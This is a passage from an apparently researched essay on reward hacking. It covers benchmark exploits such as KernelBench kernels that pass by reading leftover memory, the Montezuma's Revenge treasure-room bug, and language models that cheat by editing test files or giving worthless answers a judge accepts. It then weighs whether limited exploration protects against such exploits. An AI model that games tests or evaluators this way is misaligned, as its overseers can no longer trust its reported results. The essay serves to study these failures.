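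Lange and colleagues do not explain the memory exploit in detail, but others have described a flaw in KernelBench that is consistent with it. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), the benchmark ran the reference program before the new kernel, which could leave the correct results where the kernel could access them. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do nothing as one of the common exploits. These kernels pass because the evaluator reads their output from memory that still holds the right answer.

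If this was the flaw, finding it did not require a clever program. About 43% of the 30,615 kernels in Sakana's archive were incorrect, so the search often produced faulty kernels. A kernel that failed to write its output could pass by accident, and skipping the work would make it very fast. Even a kernel that skipped only part of the work might run faster and still pass, which would have let the search reach the exploit gradually.

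Sakana returned to the benchmark seven months after the first paper. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a revised system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks. Leaving out tasks with exploitable flaws lowered the average to 1.49 times. The paper lists nearly 90 flawed tasks.

One of these tasks ends by averaging several values into one and then applying softmax, a function that scales a set of numbers so that they add up to 1. Softmax of a single number is always 1, so the correct output is the same for every input. The evolved kernel used the value 1 and ran almost 124 times as fast as the reference. Its output was correct, so the flaw was in the task rather than the kernel. In another task, the reference program multiplied by a diagonal matrix in a needlessly slow way,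 and the evolved kernel was 51 times as fast. The first paper had presented a speed-up of at least 50 times on diagonal matrix multiplication as one of its main results.

Their replacement benchmark tests each kernel with several starting states and inputs and measures its speed in more than one way. Some kernels still fitted the test too closely. On two simpler operations, they lost much of their advantage on input sizes not used during the search.

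### Catching exploits during the search, and counting clean runs

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score may become the parent of most later programs. Its system, Vesper, has a second AI agent read the code of every program that passes the evaluator. Programs that the agent flags as exploits cannot become parents. This protects the later search even if the researchers have not yet repaired the evaluator, but only if the agent recognises the exploit.

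*AgenticEvolve* (2026) is unusual because it counts runs in which no exploit appeared. It audited 90 reported runs and 13 earlier attempts in which language models designed problem-solving rules. In the reported runs, 131 evaluations failed, and 120 of the error messages showed where the evaluator was stored. None of the audited programs used this information, read files outside its own folder or reconstructed the hidden test problems.

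Two runs used error messages to report other information. In one, a program checked whether the system would return the text of an error. A later program tried about 150 rules on made-up data and reported their rankings in an error message, which gave the model extra results to learn from. A program in the other run reported its own internal counts in the same way. Neither run revealed any of the hidden test data.

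If the 103 runs were independent and a model was equally likely to misuse the evaluator's location in each, finding no cases would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The real uncertainty is larger because the models may never have seen the location in some runs. The researchers later restricted the feedback the models receive.

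## Experiments that change how a learner explores

To find out whether an exploit depends on how a learner searches, researchers must change the search and keep the task the same. The famous cases include few such comparisons, and the one for Q*bert used three runs per method. Montezuma's Revenge is more useful because several groups have tried very different searches on it, and some found flaws in the game.

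### Montezuma's Revenge with random actions alone

DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, estimates the value of each action and explores by sometimes moving at random. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, or 50 million decisions at the usual four frames per decision. Random play earns a reward about once every half a million decisions, so it would have reached the first key about 100 times in that period. DQN mostly follows its own estimates, so it probably reached the key less often, but it may well have done so a few times and failed to learn from it.

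Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) report in *Go-Explore* that standard algorithms scored 2,500 or less and never finished the first level, even with up to 22 billion frames of experience. Agents with exploration bonuses did better. The best averaged about 11,500, and one such method finished the level in 10% of its runs. Nearly all of these agents were therefore unable to reach a flaw in the last room of the level.

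### Starting from points in a demonstration

Salimans and Chen got round this problem by starting attempts from points in a human demonstration. They moved the starting point earlier in the demonstration whenever at least 20% of the attempts matched the demonstration's score from there on. They had recorded the demonstration, which scored 71,500, with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. Their agent scored 74,500 after training for about 50 billion frames, which took two weeks on 128 graphics cards.

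The agent also did something that was not in the demonstration. Several minutes into the game, a key it had already used reappeared, which let it continue in a different way. In notes published with the code, OpenAI describes this as exploiting a flaw in the emulator. In their December 2018 paper, Salimans and Chen call it a feature of the game that they had not known about. If the game's designers meant the key to return, the agent was playing well. A test on an original console would show whether the emulator is at fault.

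The starting points probably made the key easier to find. When episodes started near the place where the key returns, the agent could come across it soon after it began playing. From the start of the game, it would first have had to play for several minutes without a fatal mistake. The agent could also leave the demonstrated route, because training rewarded it for the score and not for copying the human player.

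This explanation is untested. Salimans and Chen lacked the resources to measure how consistent their results were across runs, so it is unclear how often another agent would have used the key.

### Go-Explore and the treasure-room curse

Ecoffet and colleagues' Go-Explore restarts from states that the search itself has found, so it needs no demonstration. It also uses no neural network while exploring. It repeats four steps:

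1. Choose a saved state, favouring those that the search has seldom visited or chosen.
2. Restore the game to that state.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Shrink each screen to a coarse grey image of 11 by 8 pixels. Save the state if the image is new, or if the path to it has a higher score than the saved path, or the same score in fewer steps.

Ecoffet and colleagues ran this search 100 times, for 1.2 billion frames each, and 57 runs finished the first level. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring path used a little-known bug called the treasure room curse. The game normally moves the player out of the treasure room, the last room of the level, after a while. But a particular sequence of actions keeps the player there indefinitely, while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing.

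This is a far more precise measurement than the famous cases provide. A count of 51 out of 57 runs is compatible with a true rate between about 79% and 96%, while the Q*bert result is compatible with almost any rate. The other six runs may also have triggered the bug, because the count covers only the best path in each run.

All 57 runs had also found a legitimate way to the next level, so in most of them the search had both kinds of path and ranked the exploit higher because it scored more.

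The rules for saving states probably helped the exploit grow. Each new gem raises the path's score, so the new path replaces the old one. The replacement also resets the count of how often the search has chosen that state, which makes the search more likely to return there and collect another gem.

The runs could have found the bug even if it was hard to trigger. The successful runs finished the level after 640 million frames on average, which left about 560 million frames, or 1.4 million bursts of 100 random actions. If 1% of those bursts started in the treasure room, a one-in-6,000 chance of triggering the bug per burst would be enough for about 90% of the runs to find it.

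These paths were fixed sequences of actions in a deterministic game. In a second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues trained neural networks to match the paths' scores when the game included random disturbances. Before this phase, they removed the paths that used the bug, so their results do not show whether a policy could have learned to use it. Even legitimate paths were hard to learn. Training from a single path succeeded in only 40% of attempts, while all five runs with ten paths succeeded. The second phase took about 4.4 billion frames, several times as many as a run of the search.

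### A wider search that used the bug less

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version that used some knowledge of the game. It identified each state by the character's position, the room, the level and the keys held, and it was more likely to restart from the highest level reached so far. Over 50 runs, it visited an average of 238 rooms, compared with 35 for the first version, and it finished at least seven levels in every run. None of its best paths used the treasure-room bug.

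Both versions of the search took the same kind of random actions, but the one that explored more of the game exploited it less. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to the preference for higher levels, which drew the search away from treasure rooms it had already passed. However, they also changed how the search identified states, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the preference.

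The search may also have triggered the bug without the exploit reaching the top of the ranking. The best scores averaged about 148,000 in this version and 57,000 in the first, so an exploit needed a higher score to rank first in this version.

The follow-up paper, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), describes a different flaw affecting the same room: the emulator does not let a player on their last life move on to the next level. One of the paper's agents had learned to sacrifice lives, because dying did not lower its score and could get it past a hazard or back to a room's entrance. It therefore often reached the treasure room on its last life and got stuck. The researchers fixed this by ending the episode at the first death. The 2019 searches already ended episodes that way, so the last-life flaw does not explain the 51 exploits.

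The follow-up also applied the search to other Atari games. On Q*bert, the best scores averaged 999,975 over five runs. The paper does not describe how the search reached these scores, so they may or may not have come from the blinking-platform bug.

### Why returning first makes rare behaviour easier to find

A learner that explores with action noise has to return to a promising place before it can try something new there, and the noise can keep it from getting back. Ecoffet and colleagues call this derailment. If the route takes 300 exact decisions and a single random action spoils it, a learner with a 1% chance of a random action at each decision arrives in 4.9% of episodes. If the chance is 5%, it arrives in about one episode in 5 million.

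Lowering the noise to 1% gets the agent there more often, but then only about one of its next 100 actions is random. Restoring a saved state avoids this trade-off, because the agent always arrives and all of its next 100 actions can be random.

A robot task in the follow-up paper tests the difference more directly. A simulated arm with nine independently controlled joints had to put an object on one of four shelves and received a reward only when it succeeded. The table compares three methods on this task.

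| Method | Runs | Frames per run | Runs that found the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with ordinary action noise | 20 | 1 billion | 0 |
| PPO with an exploration bonus | 40 | 2 billion | 0 |
| Random actions from restored states | 200 | 20 million | 200 |

The second and third methods used the same description of the robot's state, so better information does not explain the gap. But they differed in more than restarts, because the third method acted completely at random after each restart, while PPO was training a policy.

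Ecoffet and colleagues examined 20 of the runs with an exploration bonus. The arm touched and gripped the object in all 20, but in 18 it visited the gripping states at most a tenth as often as the touching states. It had discovered the grip and earned a bonus for it but could not repeat it reliably, so the main difficulty, at least in this task, was retention.

The follow-up also compared random actions with a learned policy inside the same runs. In this version, the agent used a policy to return to a chosen state, then explored either by taking random actions or by following the policy towards new goals, with equal probability. At the start of training, both methods found new states at about the same rate. Overall, the policy found roughly four times as many new states as random actions did, both in Montezuma's Revenge and in Pitfall, another Atari game.

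This is one of the cleanest comparisons of exploration methods because the agent used a randomly chosen method each time. It supports the idea that learned skills help a learner reach new behaviour, as they seem to have helped the hide-and-seek seekers that learned to surf. But the experiment counted new states, most of which are not exploits.

### A newer search and its discovery times

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) combines restarts with population search. For Montezuma's Revenge, the search runs 128 copies of the game in four groups. Each copy holds one random action for a short stretch, with occasional random changes. Copies that lose a life restart from the survivor with the highest score. If survivors tie, the search picks the one with the least familiar screen, measured by a neural network's prediction error.

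They discovered a new bug in Montezuma's Revenge and kept the search from exploiting it by treating the state it leads to as a death. Their 100 reported runs therefore do not measure how often the search would have used the bug. When they tested trained policies, they also guarded against the treasure-room bug by discarding any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points.

Mhammedi and Cohan also changed parts of the search while keeping the game the same. When they chose the survivor at random instead of by unfamiliarity, the search did not finish the first level in eight runs. Choosing at random seems to have removed the ranking by score as well, so the loss of unfamiliarity may not explain the whole failure. Either way, random actions and restarts were not enough without a good rule for choosing where to restart.

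They also recorded when each of 100 runs first completed four simulated robot tasks. The table gives the number of frames.

| Task | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Earliest run | Latest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer in a nail | 26,797 | 13,983 | 24,142 | 4,713 | 73,306 |
| Open a door | 272,688 | 200,824 | 224,338 | 17,086 | 943,066 |
| Move a ball to a target | 275,372 | 839,815 | 69,546 | 2,137 | 8,015,087 |
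| Walk through a maze | 10,161,272 | 6,697,736 | 8,517,186 | 3,078,412 | 48,332,904 |

These are intended tasks, but the same measurements could show whether an exploit is a rare accident or the end of a series of steps. If a discovery has the same small chance in every frame, the standard deviation of the waiting time is about equal to the mean, and the earliest of 100 runs should succeed after about a hundredth of the mean. If the discovery requires k steps in sequence, each with the same average wait, the standard deviation falls to the mean total wait divided by √k.

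In the maze, the earliest run took about 30 times as long as would be expected from a single accident. For the nail, the standard deviation is about half the mean, as it would be with roughly four equal steps. The nail task had at least one stepping stone, because the search earned a point when the robot hand first touched the hammer.

The ball task had the same kind of stepping stone, but its waiting times varied much more than we would expect if each run depended on a single accident. The positions of the ball and the target differed considerably between runs, so some runs probably had a much easier task. A wide spread in waiting times is therefore weak evidence of a rare accident unless every run starts from the same situation.

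### Random networks and genetic algorithms

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) compared ways of searching through network weights on 13 Atari games. Its genetic algorithm tests about 1,000 networks per generation and fills the next generation with randomly altered copies of the best ones. It also retests the top ten on 30 more episodes each and keeps the best one unchanged. The evolution strategy that found the Q*bert bug had neither safeguard.

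Random search, which doesn't improve networks gradually, beat DQN on 3 of the 13 games, A3C on 6 and OpenAI's evolution strategy on 3. The genetic algorithm beat random search on every game, so building on good networks helped, but some high-scoring policies were common enough to find by chance. In Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm's median score passed DQN's final score within one generation.

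The comparison with DQN and A3C has several confounds. The genetic algorithm used 1 billion frames per run, five times as many as DQN. Such and colleagues took the DQN and A3C scores from earlier papers, and A3C's games began at positions human players had reached. The comparison with random search is more informative because random search and the genetic algorithm both vary the network's weights. But all these results are scores, and a high score can come from either skilled play or an exploit.

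Such and colleagues also ran the genetic algorithm for six times as many frames, and its score rose in all 13 games. This comparison isolates the effect of longer training, but it does not show how much of the gain came from finding something new and how much came from improving what the search had already found.

Another experiment changed only what the genetic algorithm selected for. The task was a maze in which heading for the highest immediate reward leads to a dead end. Selecting for reward failed, as did DQN, A3C and the evolution strategy. The genetic algorithm solved the maze when it ignored the reward and selected the networks whose behaviour differed most from earlier behaviour.

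A search that selects for novelty could also reach exploits that have no rewarded intermediate steps. The collision bug that threw Sims's creatures into the air may be an example. But selection for novelty no longer favours an exploit once it is familiar, so a designer would have to save the behaviour or switch back to selecting for score to keep it.

### Searching for bugs on purpose

Game developers want to find exploits before players do, which gives them a practical reason to compare search methods. *Wuji* (2019) describes a testing system that combines evolution with reinforcement learning. The system balances winning, which takes the agent deeper into the game, against exploring, which takes it to unusual places. In tests on a simple game and two commercial ones, it found three previously unknown bugs in the commercial games, which the developers confirmed.

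Both goals may be necessary, because an agent that only explores may never survive long enough to see the later parts of a game, and one that only tries to win has little reason to walk into walls. The three bugs came from the combined system, so they cannot be credited to evolution or reinforcement learning alone.

In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), testers wrote rewards for whatever they wanted the agents to investigate, and the agents found bugs, exploits and unintended ways to play in several types of game. The choice of reward matters, much as the definition of a new state did for the exploration bonuses in hide-and-seek.

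*Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) compares its own language-model system, TITAN, with three professional testers, a simpler language-model agent and *Wuji*. They all attempted the same 20 tasks from two commercial online games, and the researchers compared the tasks they completed and the bugs they detected. The games were the same for all of them, but the methods differ in prior knowledge as well as in how they search. A language model may detect a bug that a reinforcement learner would play through.

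### Larger models and longer training

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the learner's capability by changing the size of the model, the length of training and how finely the agent could control its actions. They wrote nine faulty rewards across four environments, trained agents on them, and separately measured how well the agents did on the true reward.

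The true reward dropped for five of the nine faulty rewards. Pan and colleagues also found four phase transitions, which they define as sudden qualitative shifts in behaviour as model capacity increases. An agent that looks safe at one size can therefore behave very differently at a slightly larger one.

One type of fault, misweighting, gives the right goals the wrong relative importance. In Pan and colleagues' example, the true reward for a traffic task combines commute time with acceleration, which affects carbon emissions. A reward that gives acceleration too little weight is wrong in every episode, so the agent does not have to find the flaw by chance, as it might with a hidden bug. It only has to become good enough at pursuing the faulty reward.

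An agent can switch suddenly to an exploit that it discovered earlier. Suppose an agent of capability c can earn 20 + 2c points by doing the task properly and 10 + 4c by exploiting the reward. At a capability of 4, proper play earns 28 points and the exploit earns 26, while at 6 they earn 32 and 34. An agent that knows both strategies will switch when c passes 5, even though both scores rise smoothly.

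The effect of model size is also hard to interpret, because a larger network may discover an exploit sooner, carry it out more precisely or remember it better. To tell these apart, researchers could show the smaller model the exploit during training. If it then adopts the exploit, it had failed only to discover it, and if it still does not, the exploit is probably too hard for it to carry out or remember.

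### Which causes researchers have isolated

Longer training has the clearest link to an actual exploit, because the blinking bug in Q*bert and box surfing both appeared in later policies but not in earlier ones from the same runs. But the extra training gave the learner both more attempts and more skill, and neither experiment separated their effects.

The evidence on random exploration is less direct, because none of these experiments varied the amount of action noise on one task and counted the exploits. Go-Explore shows that random actions can find the treasure-room bug in most runs that finish the level, provided the search can restart from saved states. In the closest result, Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers per problem could make a language model's exploit take over sooner, but a larger sample also changes the group that the algorithm scores each answer against.

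Such and colleagues' maze experiment isolated one part of population search, the rule for selecting survivors. In that experiment, the rule determined whether the search solved the task, not whether it found an exploit. The Q*bert comparison between two evolution strategies had too few runs to show whether the selection rule mattered.

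## What the cases imply for limited exploration as a safeguard

Researchers have seldom varied exploration on its own, but every exploit still tests the limited-exploration argument, because some learner found it. The argument has three premises:

- Training reinforces only behaviour that occurs.
- Extreme strategies are very unlikely to occur.
- Realistic training does not make up for their rarity, either by giving the learner enough attempts or by making such strategies more likely along the way.

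If all three are true, training will seldom produce an extreme strategy, even one that would earn the highest possible score.

### Who makes the argument, and who disputes it

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues against expecting capable agents to come to value reward for its own sake. An agent that did might seize the button that delivers its reward instead of doing its task. One argument for expecting such agents relies on convergence theorems, which guarantee that certain algorithms eventually find the best policy for their reward. Value iteration, for example, stores an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly passes high values back to the situations that lead there. In Turner's illustration, a learner with this guarantee would cross the world to take cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough.

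Turner replies that real agents do not meet the theorems' conditions. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself, so "real-world general RL agents won't explore like that because that would be stupid". Turner argues that the algorithm won't make an agent try tampering with its own reward for the same reason.

An agent might press the button by accident early in training and then learn to press it again. To prevent this, Turner proposes keeping the button away from the agent until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. Turner expects that by then, an agent that has learned to care about putting trash away will not press the button, because doing so would weaken that goal.

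*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023) makes a similar point about ice cream, which people acquire a taste for only after eating some and finding it rewarding. Pope's advice to developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", but he grants that this is not easy, since many systems learn from reward functions whose exact shape their creators do not know. The classic exploits show this difficulty, since in each case the designers rewarded a behaviour they had not thought of.

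Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against a different claim, that future systems will probably scheme, or pretend to share our aims while pursuing others. Their case does not rest on limited exploration, but their account of reinforcement learning supports the premise that extreme strategies are rare. They describe training as a kind of imitation, in which the learner copies its better-than-expected attempts and avoids repeating the worse ones. When training also penalises the learner for moving away from its starting policy, they compare it to Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

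A standard formula shows how much protection this gives. Under such a penalty, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the starting policy, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose an exploit starts at one in a million and earns 1 point, while all other answers earn nothing. With β = 0.1, the best policy uses the exploit about 2% of the time. With β = 0.05, it uses it 99.8% of the time. A low starting probability therefore protects against an exploit only if the penalty is strong enough, or if the learner never produces the exploit during training.

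A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay objects to arguments based on how few policies can deceive anyone, arguing that training has already overcome that improbability in a very capable system. The objection applies to exploration too, since training changes which strategies are likely. Another common objection is that Turner's argument covers too few systems. A note that Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradients, such as PPO. That excludes agents that plan with a model of their world, which can evaluate strategies they have never tried.

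None of the classic exploits contradicts Turner's main conclusion. A boat circling a lagoon doesn't show whether it values reward itself or has learned to hit targets. The exploits test only the claim about what exploration will and will not find.

### The main cases side by side

The table lists what OpenAI, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Lehman and colleagues reported about the best-known exploits. It also includes the gridworld boat of Leike and colleagues and the Montezuma's Revenge searches of Ecoffet and colleagues, which are better documented. Entries marked "probably" are inferences.

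| Exploit | Source of variation | Experience | Runs that found it | Stepping stones | Main gaps in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat circles a lagoon | Probably action noise | Not reported | At least 1; total not reported | Probably: every target scores | Algorithm, training time, number of runs |
| Gridworld boat steps back and forth | Action noise | 1 million moves per run | Not reported; 20 runs per algorithm, best 15 averaged | Every arrow scores | Results of individual runs |
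| Q*bert platforms blink | Parameter noise with selection | 10 hours on 400 CPUs | 1 of 3 | Completing the level scores; a near miss probably does not | Total frames, first occurrence |
| Hide-and-seek seekers surf on boxes | Action noise in self-play | 380 million episodes | 3 runs plotted; no count per run | Boxes, ramps and the locking of ramps | First occurrence, timing in each run |
| Sims's swimmers twitch | Mutation with selection | Not reported | Not reported | Probably: faster twitching gains more energy | Generations, number of runs |
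| Feldt's brake overflows | Random programs, then mutation with selection | Almost none | Not reported | Probably none | Population size, number of runs |
| Montezuma's Revenge player stays in the treasure room | Random actions from restored states | 1.2 billion frames per run | 51 of 100, counting best paths only | Earlier rooms, then each new gem | Whether a policy could learn it |

### Training reinforces what occurs, and sometimes more

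All seven cases are consistent with the premise that training reinforces only behaviour that occurs. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this premise more directly. They trained a small language model on maths problems and used a second language model to judge its answers. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". The model almost never gave such answers unaided, so they first fine-tuned it on examples that included 14 worthless patterns at different rates.

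Before training, they calculated each pattern's exposure, the average number of rewarded examples to expect in one training step:

exposure = N × p × f,

where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of the model's answers that follow the pattern, and f is the share of those that the judge accepts. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most readily came first in only six. A flaw in the judge therefore mattered only to the extent that the model's own behaviour reached it.

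Lyu and colleagues then seeded only two patterns at a time, pairing a more common pattern with one that the judge accepted more often. Exposure correctly identified the first exploit in all six runs. In four of them, the pattern that the judge was less likely to accept took hold first because the model initially produced it 3.6 to 5.6 times as often as the other. In three of those four, the more readily accepted pattern had replaced it by the end of training.

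Training on one task can also change behaviour on others, because the same network weights affect many situations. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that models which had learned to cheat on number puzzles also cheated on ordinary programming tests on which they had not trained. A learner may therefore start a new task already inclined towards an exploit.

### An extreme strategy need not be rare

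The premise that extreme strategies are unlikely to occur links how drastic a strategy is to how often a learner would try it. Both are separate from whether the strategy is unintended, meaning that the designer did not want it. In the examples that Turner, Belrose and Pope give, an extreme strategy has drastic effects: the agent takes control of its reward, breaks into a server or blackmails people. The gridworld boat's dithering is unintended but harmless, while a controller that shuts down a power station in an emergency does something drastic that its designer intended.

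Most of the classic exploits are unintended but not extreme. Lehman and colleagues report that when researchers limited how much processor time an evolved program could use, the search produced programs that slept forever and so used none. These exploits are therefore weak evidence that learners will find extreme strategies, but better evidence about whether designers can judge which strategies a search is likely to reach.

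Belrose and Pope give an example in which they expect heavy search to produce unintended plans but not extreme ones. A hospital's planning system asks a language model for N surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If N is very large, they expect plans such as cleaning the operating room over and over without ever operating. They don't expect blackmail, because it wouldn't get the best score from a classifier trained on ordinary medical plans. In this example, the scoring rule protects against blackmail, so searching harder would not remove that protection.

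The classic cases partly support this view, since searches often ended with something dull that scored well. But some evolved programs took drastic steps that were not hard to find. The program that deleted the correct answers needed only a single command, and the tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents needed only a huge coordinate, which its encoding made easy to produce. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, an evolved optical system beat the best earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. If nothing in the specification limits thickness, 20 metres may be no harder to reach than 2 centimetres. A strategy that shocks us can still be easy to find, depending on what the learner can do in one step and how it represents its choices.

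Exploits can also be easier to find than the intended solution. Lehman and colleagues say this often happens in evolution. In one experiment, researchers evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat. Food and poison always alternated, so the best networks reversed their response to the last object. They needed almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers fixed the problem by putting the objects in random order.

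When the exploit is the easier discovery, restricting exploration cannot separate the two. Suppose that a learner finds the intended strategy with probability p_i per episode and the exploit with probability p_e, and that neither changes during training. A designer wants at least a 95% chance of finding the intended strategy and at most a 5% chance of finding the exploit. The number of episodes N must then satisfy

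N ≥ 3.0 / p_i and N ≤ 0.051 / p_e.

Limited exploration can reliably find the intended strategy and miss the exploit only if the intended strategy is at least 58 times as likely as the exploit. In the gridworld, a boat moving at random is 1,024 times as likely to start by dithering back and forth as by completing a straight lap. On these assumptions, a boat that played long enough to find the lap would almost certainly find the exploit first.

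### Whether training makes up for rarity

Some of the cases support the premise that realistic amounts of training don't find rare exploits. Box surfing took 380 million episodes to appear, and a team that ran fewer would not have seen it. Two of the three Q*bert runs ended without a policy that triggered the blinking bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues observed that both of their search methods often stayed on the same plateau for long periods, and their Seaquest agent usually didn't learn to come up for air. A search that misses such a simple skill will probably also miss many exploits that are harder to reach.

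In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers before fine-tuning followed any of the 14 worthless patterns. In the main runs, the model had given between 234 and 804 rewarded answers that followed a pattern by the time exploitation took hold. At the original rate, it would need about 2.2 million answers to produce 234 rewarded examples across all the patterns, even if the judge accepted every one. That is about 8,400 training steps, 28 times the length of their runs. Their unseeded runs showed no exploitation, as one would expect from this calculation.

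But the calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, and in several classic cases it probably did not. Box surfing became likely only after the seekers could handle boxes and climb ramps and the hiders had made ordinary ramp use fail. Intermediate steps like these let an agent reach an unlikely strategy through a series of likelier ones. A designer who estimates the chance of the final strategy from the agent's behaviour at the start of training will therefore greatly underestimate it.

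If limited exploration is a safeguard, commercial and scientific progress keeps weakening it, because designers work to remove the obstacles that keep a learner from remote strategies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues treat local optima as a weakness and suggest fixing it by rewarding behaviour that differs from what the search has already tried. Baker and colleagues call for algorithms that need less experience. Go-Explore explored better than earlier methods, which let it finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge and also led it to the treasure-room bug. A company that wants its system to find new proofs or faster programs likewise has a reason to pay for a wider search.

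A wider search does not always lead to more exploitation, however. The version of Go-Explore that visited the most rooms had no treasure-room exploits among its best paths. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds for language models and finds that too little exploration can preserve an exploit. The models are skilled enough at the start to settle on a locally rewarding strategy before they discover the safe one. Limiting exploration keeps a learner close to its early behaviour, which helps only if that behaviour is acceptable.

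The classic exploits also stayed inside games and simulators, but that doesn't support the safeguard, because no amount of exploration would have let the agents act outside them. The CoastRunners boat could only play its game, and the hide-and-seek agents could only move, grab and lock. These limits on their actions protected the outside world, much as Turner's advice to keep the button out of reach would. The program that deleted the answer files could take more kinds of action, because it ran as ordinary software on a computer.

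A training run may stay clean for reasons other than limited exploration. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. On easy ones, some worthless patterns had exposures as high as 9.4, well above the level that led to exploitation on hard problems, but the model did not adopt them. It had found the exploits and the judge had rewarded them, but the reward had less effect because most of the other answers in the group were correct and had earned it too. An accepted exploit on a hard problem carried about 2.6 times as much weight. Someone who saw only the final policies might credit limited exploration for the lack of exploitation on easy problems, when the cause was the reward's weaker effect.

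### Which searches get counted

The famous cases cannot show how often learners find exploits, because people chose them for their results. Collections of these cases seldom include runs that ended in ordinary failure or in the intended behaviour. If 1,000 projects each had a flaw in their scoring rule and 3% of the learners found it, there would be 30 exploits, enough for a memorable collection. If 90% found it, there would be 900, but a collection of the best 30 would look much the same.

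Exploits also go unreported, because researchers usually fix the flaw and publish only the final experiment. Others may go unnoticed. Krcah saw that some of his creatures had scored nearly ten times as much as earlier jumpers, and discovered the somersault only by watching them. If the exploit had raised the score by only a tenth, he might have mistaken it for good jumping.

Flaws that no learner has found are the hardest to count. Each may be a success for limited exploration, but a clean run looks the same whether the learner missed a flaw or there was none to find. Researchers can tell which is true by planting a known flaw or measuring an existing one in advance, as Lyu and colleagues did with their judges. Even with a known flaw, a few clean runs are weak evidence. The three main control runs without seeded patterns in that study showed no exploitation, but that result alone is compatible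 with a true rate of up to 63%. The calculation from the model's starting behaviour is much stronger evidence.

Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know about it. The same hindsight bias applies to the stepping stones that led to it. Anyone who knows that the seekers ended up surfing can describe a sensible path from ramps to boxes, but the same skills could have led to many other strategies that never appeared. Records of the intermediate policies would show whether the path was as smooth as it looks.

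These biases act in opposite directions, and there is no reason to think they cancel out. One well-documented exploit is enough to disprove the claim that learners never reach strategies their designers thought they were unlikely to find. Estimating how often this happens would require a list of training runs compiled before anyone knew the results.

### Language models start with more than random behaviour

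The classic learners began with random actions, random weights or random programs. A language model begins reinforcement learning after training on a great deal of text, including code, descriptions of tests and stories about cheating. Such a model may need only one familiar sentence or command to carry out a strategy that a random learner would almost never assemble. Turner wrote that pretraining changes the starting point in a way that *Reward is not the optimization target* had not analysed. The estimates for Q*bert or hide-and-seek are therefore weak evidence of how rare an exploit is for a language model. An exploit must still occur and earn reward before training can reinforce it. Developers can measure in advance how often it occurs by sampling the model, and whether it earns reward by testing the model's judge.

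The starting policy can provide protection, but that protection is easy to lose. Khalifa and colleagues gave eight models number puzzles and let them edit the file that tested their answers. Only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned models that had not cheated on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model. They had kept every example that passed the test, including cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the set, or fewer than 200 examples. Most of these models then began to cheat during reinforcement learning, typically within 100 steps, and one cheated in more than 96% of its final answers. Llama3.1-8B still hardly cheated. The examples had already demonstrated the exploit, so the fine-tuned models did not have to discover it by exploring.

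Reinforcement learning may also make exploitation more common on tasks outside training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a closely related model with additional reinforcement learning, on identical tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* calls this strong evidence of an association, while the survey calls it suggestive. The survey's wording seems more accurate, because the comparison covers only one pair of models and does not show whether DeepSeek-R1-Zero found new exploits through exploration or became more likely to use ones it had already learned.
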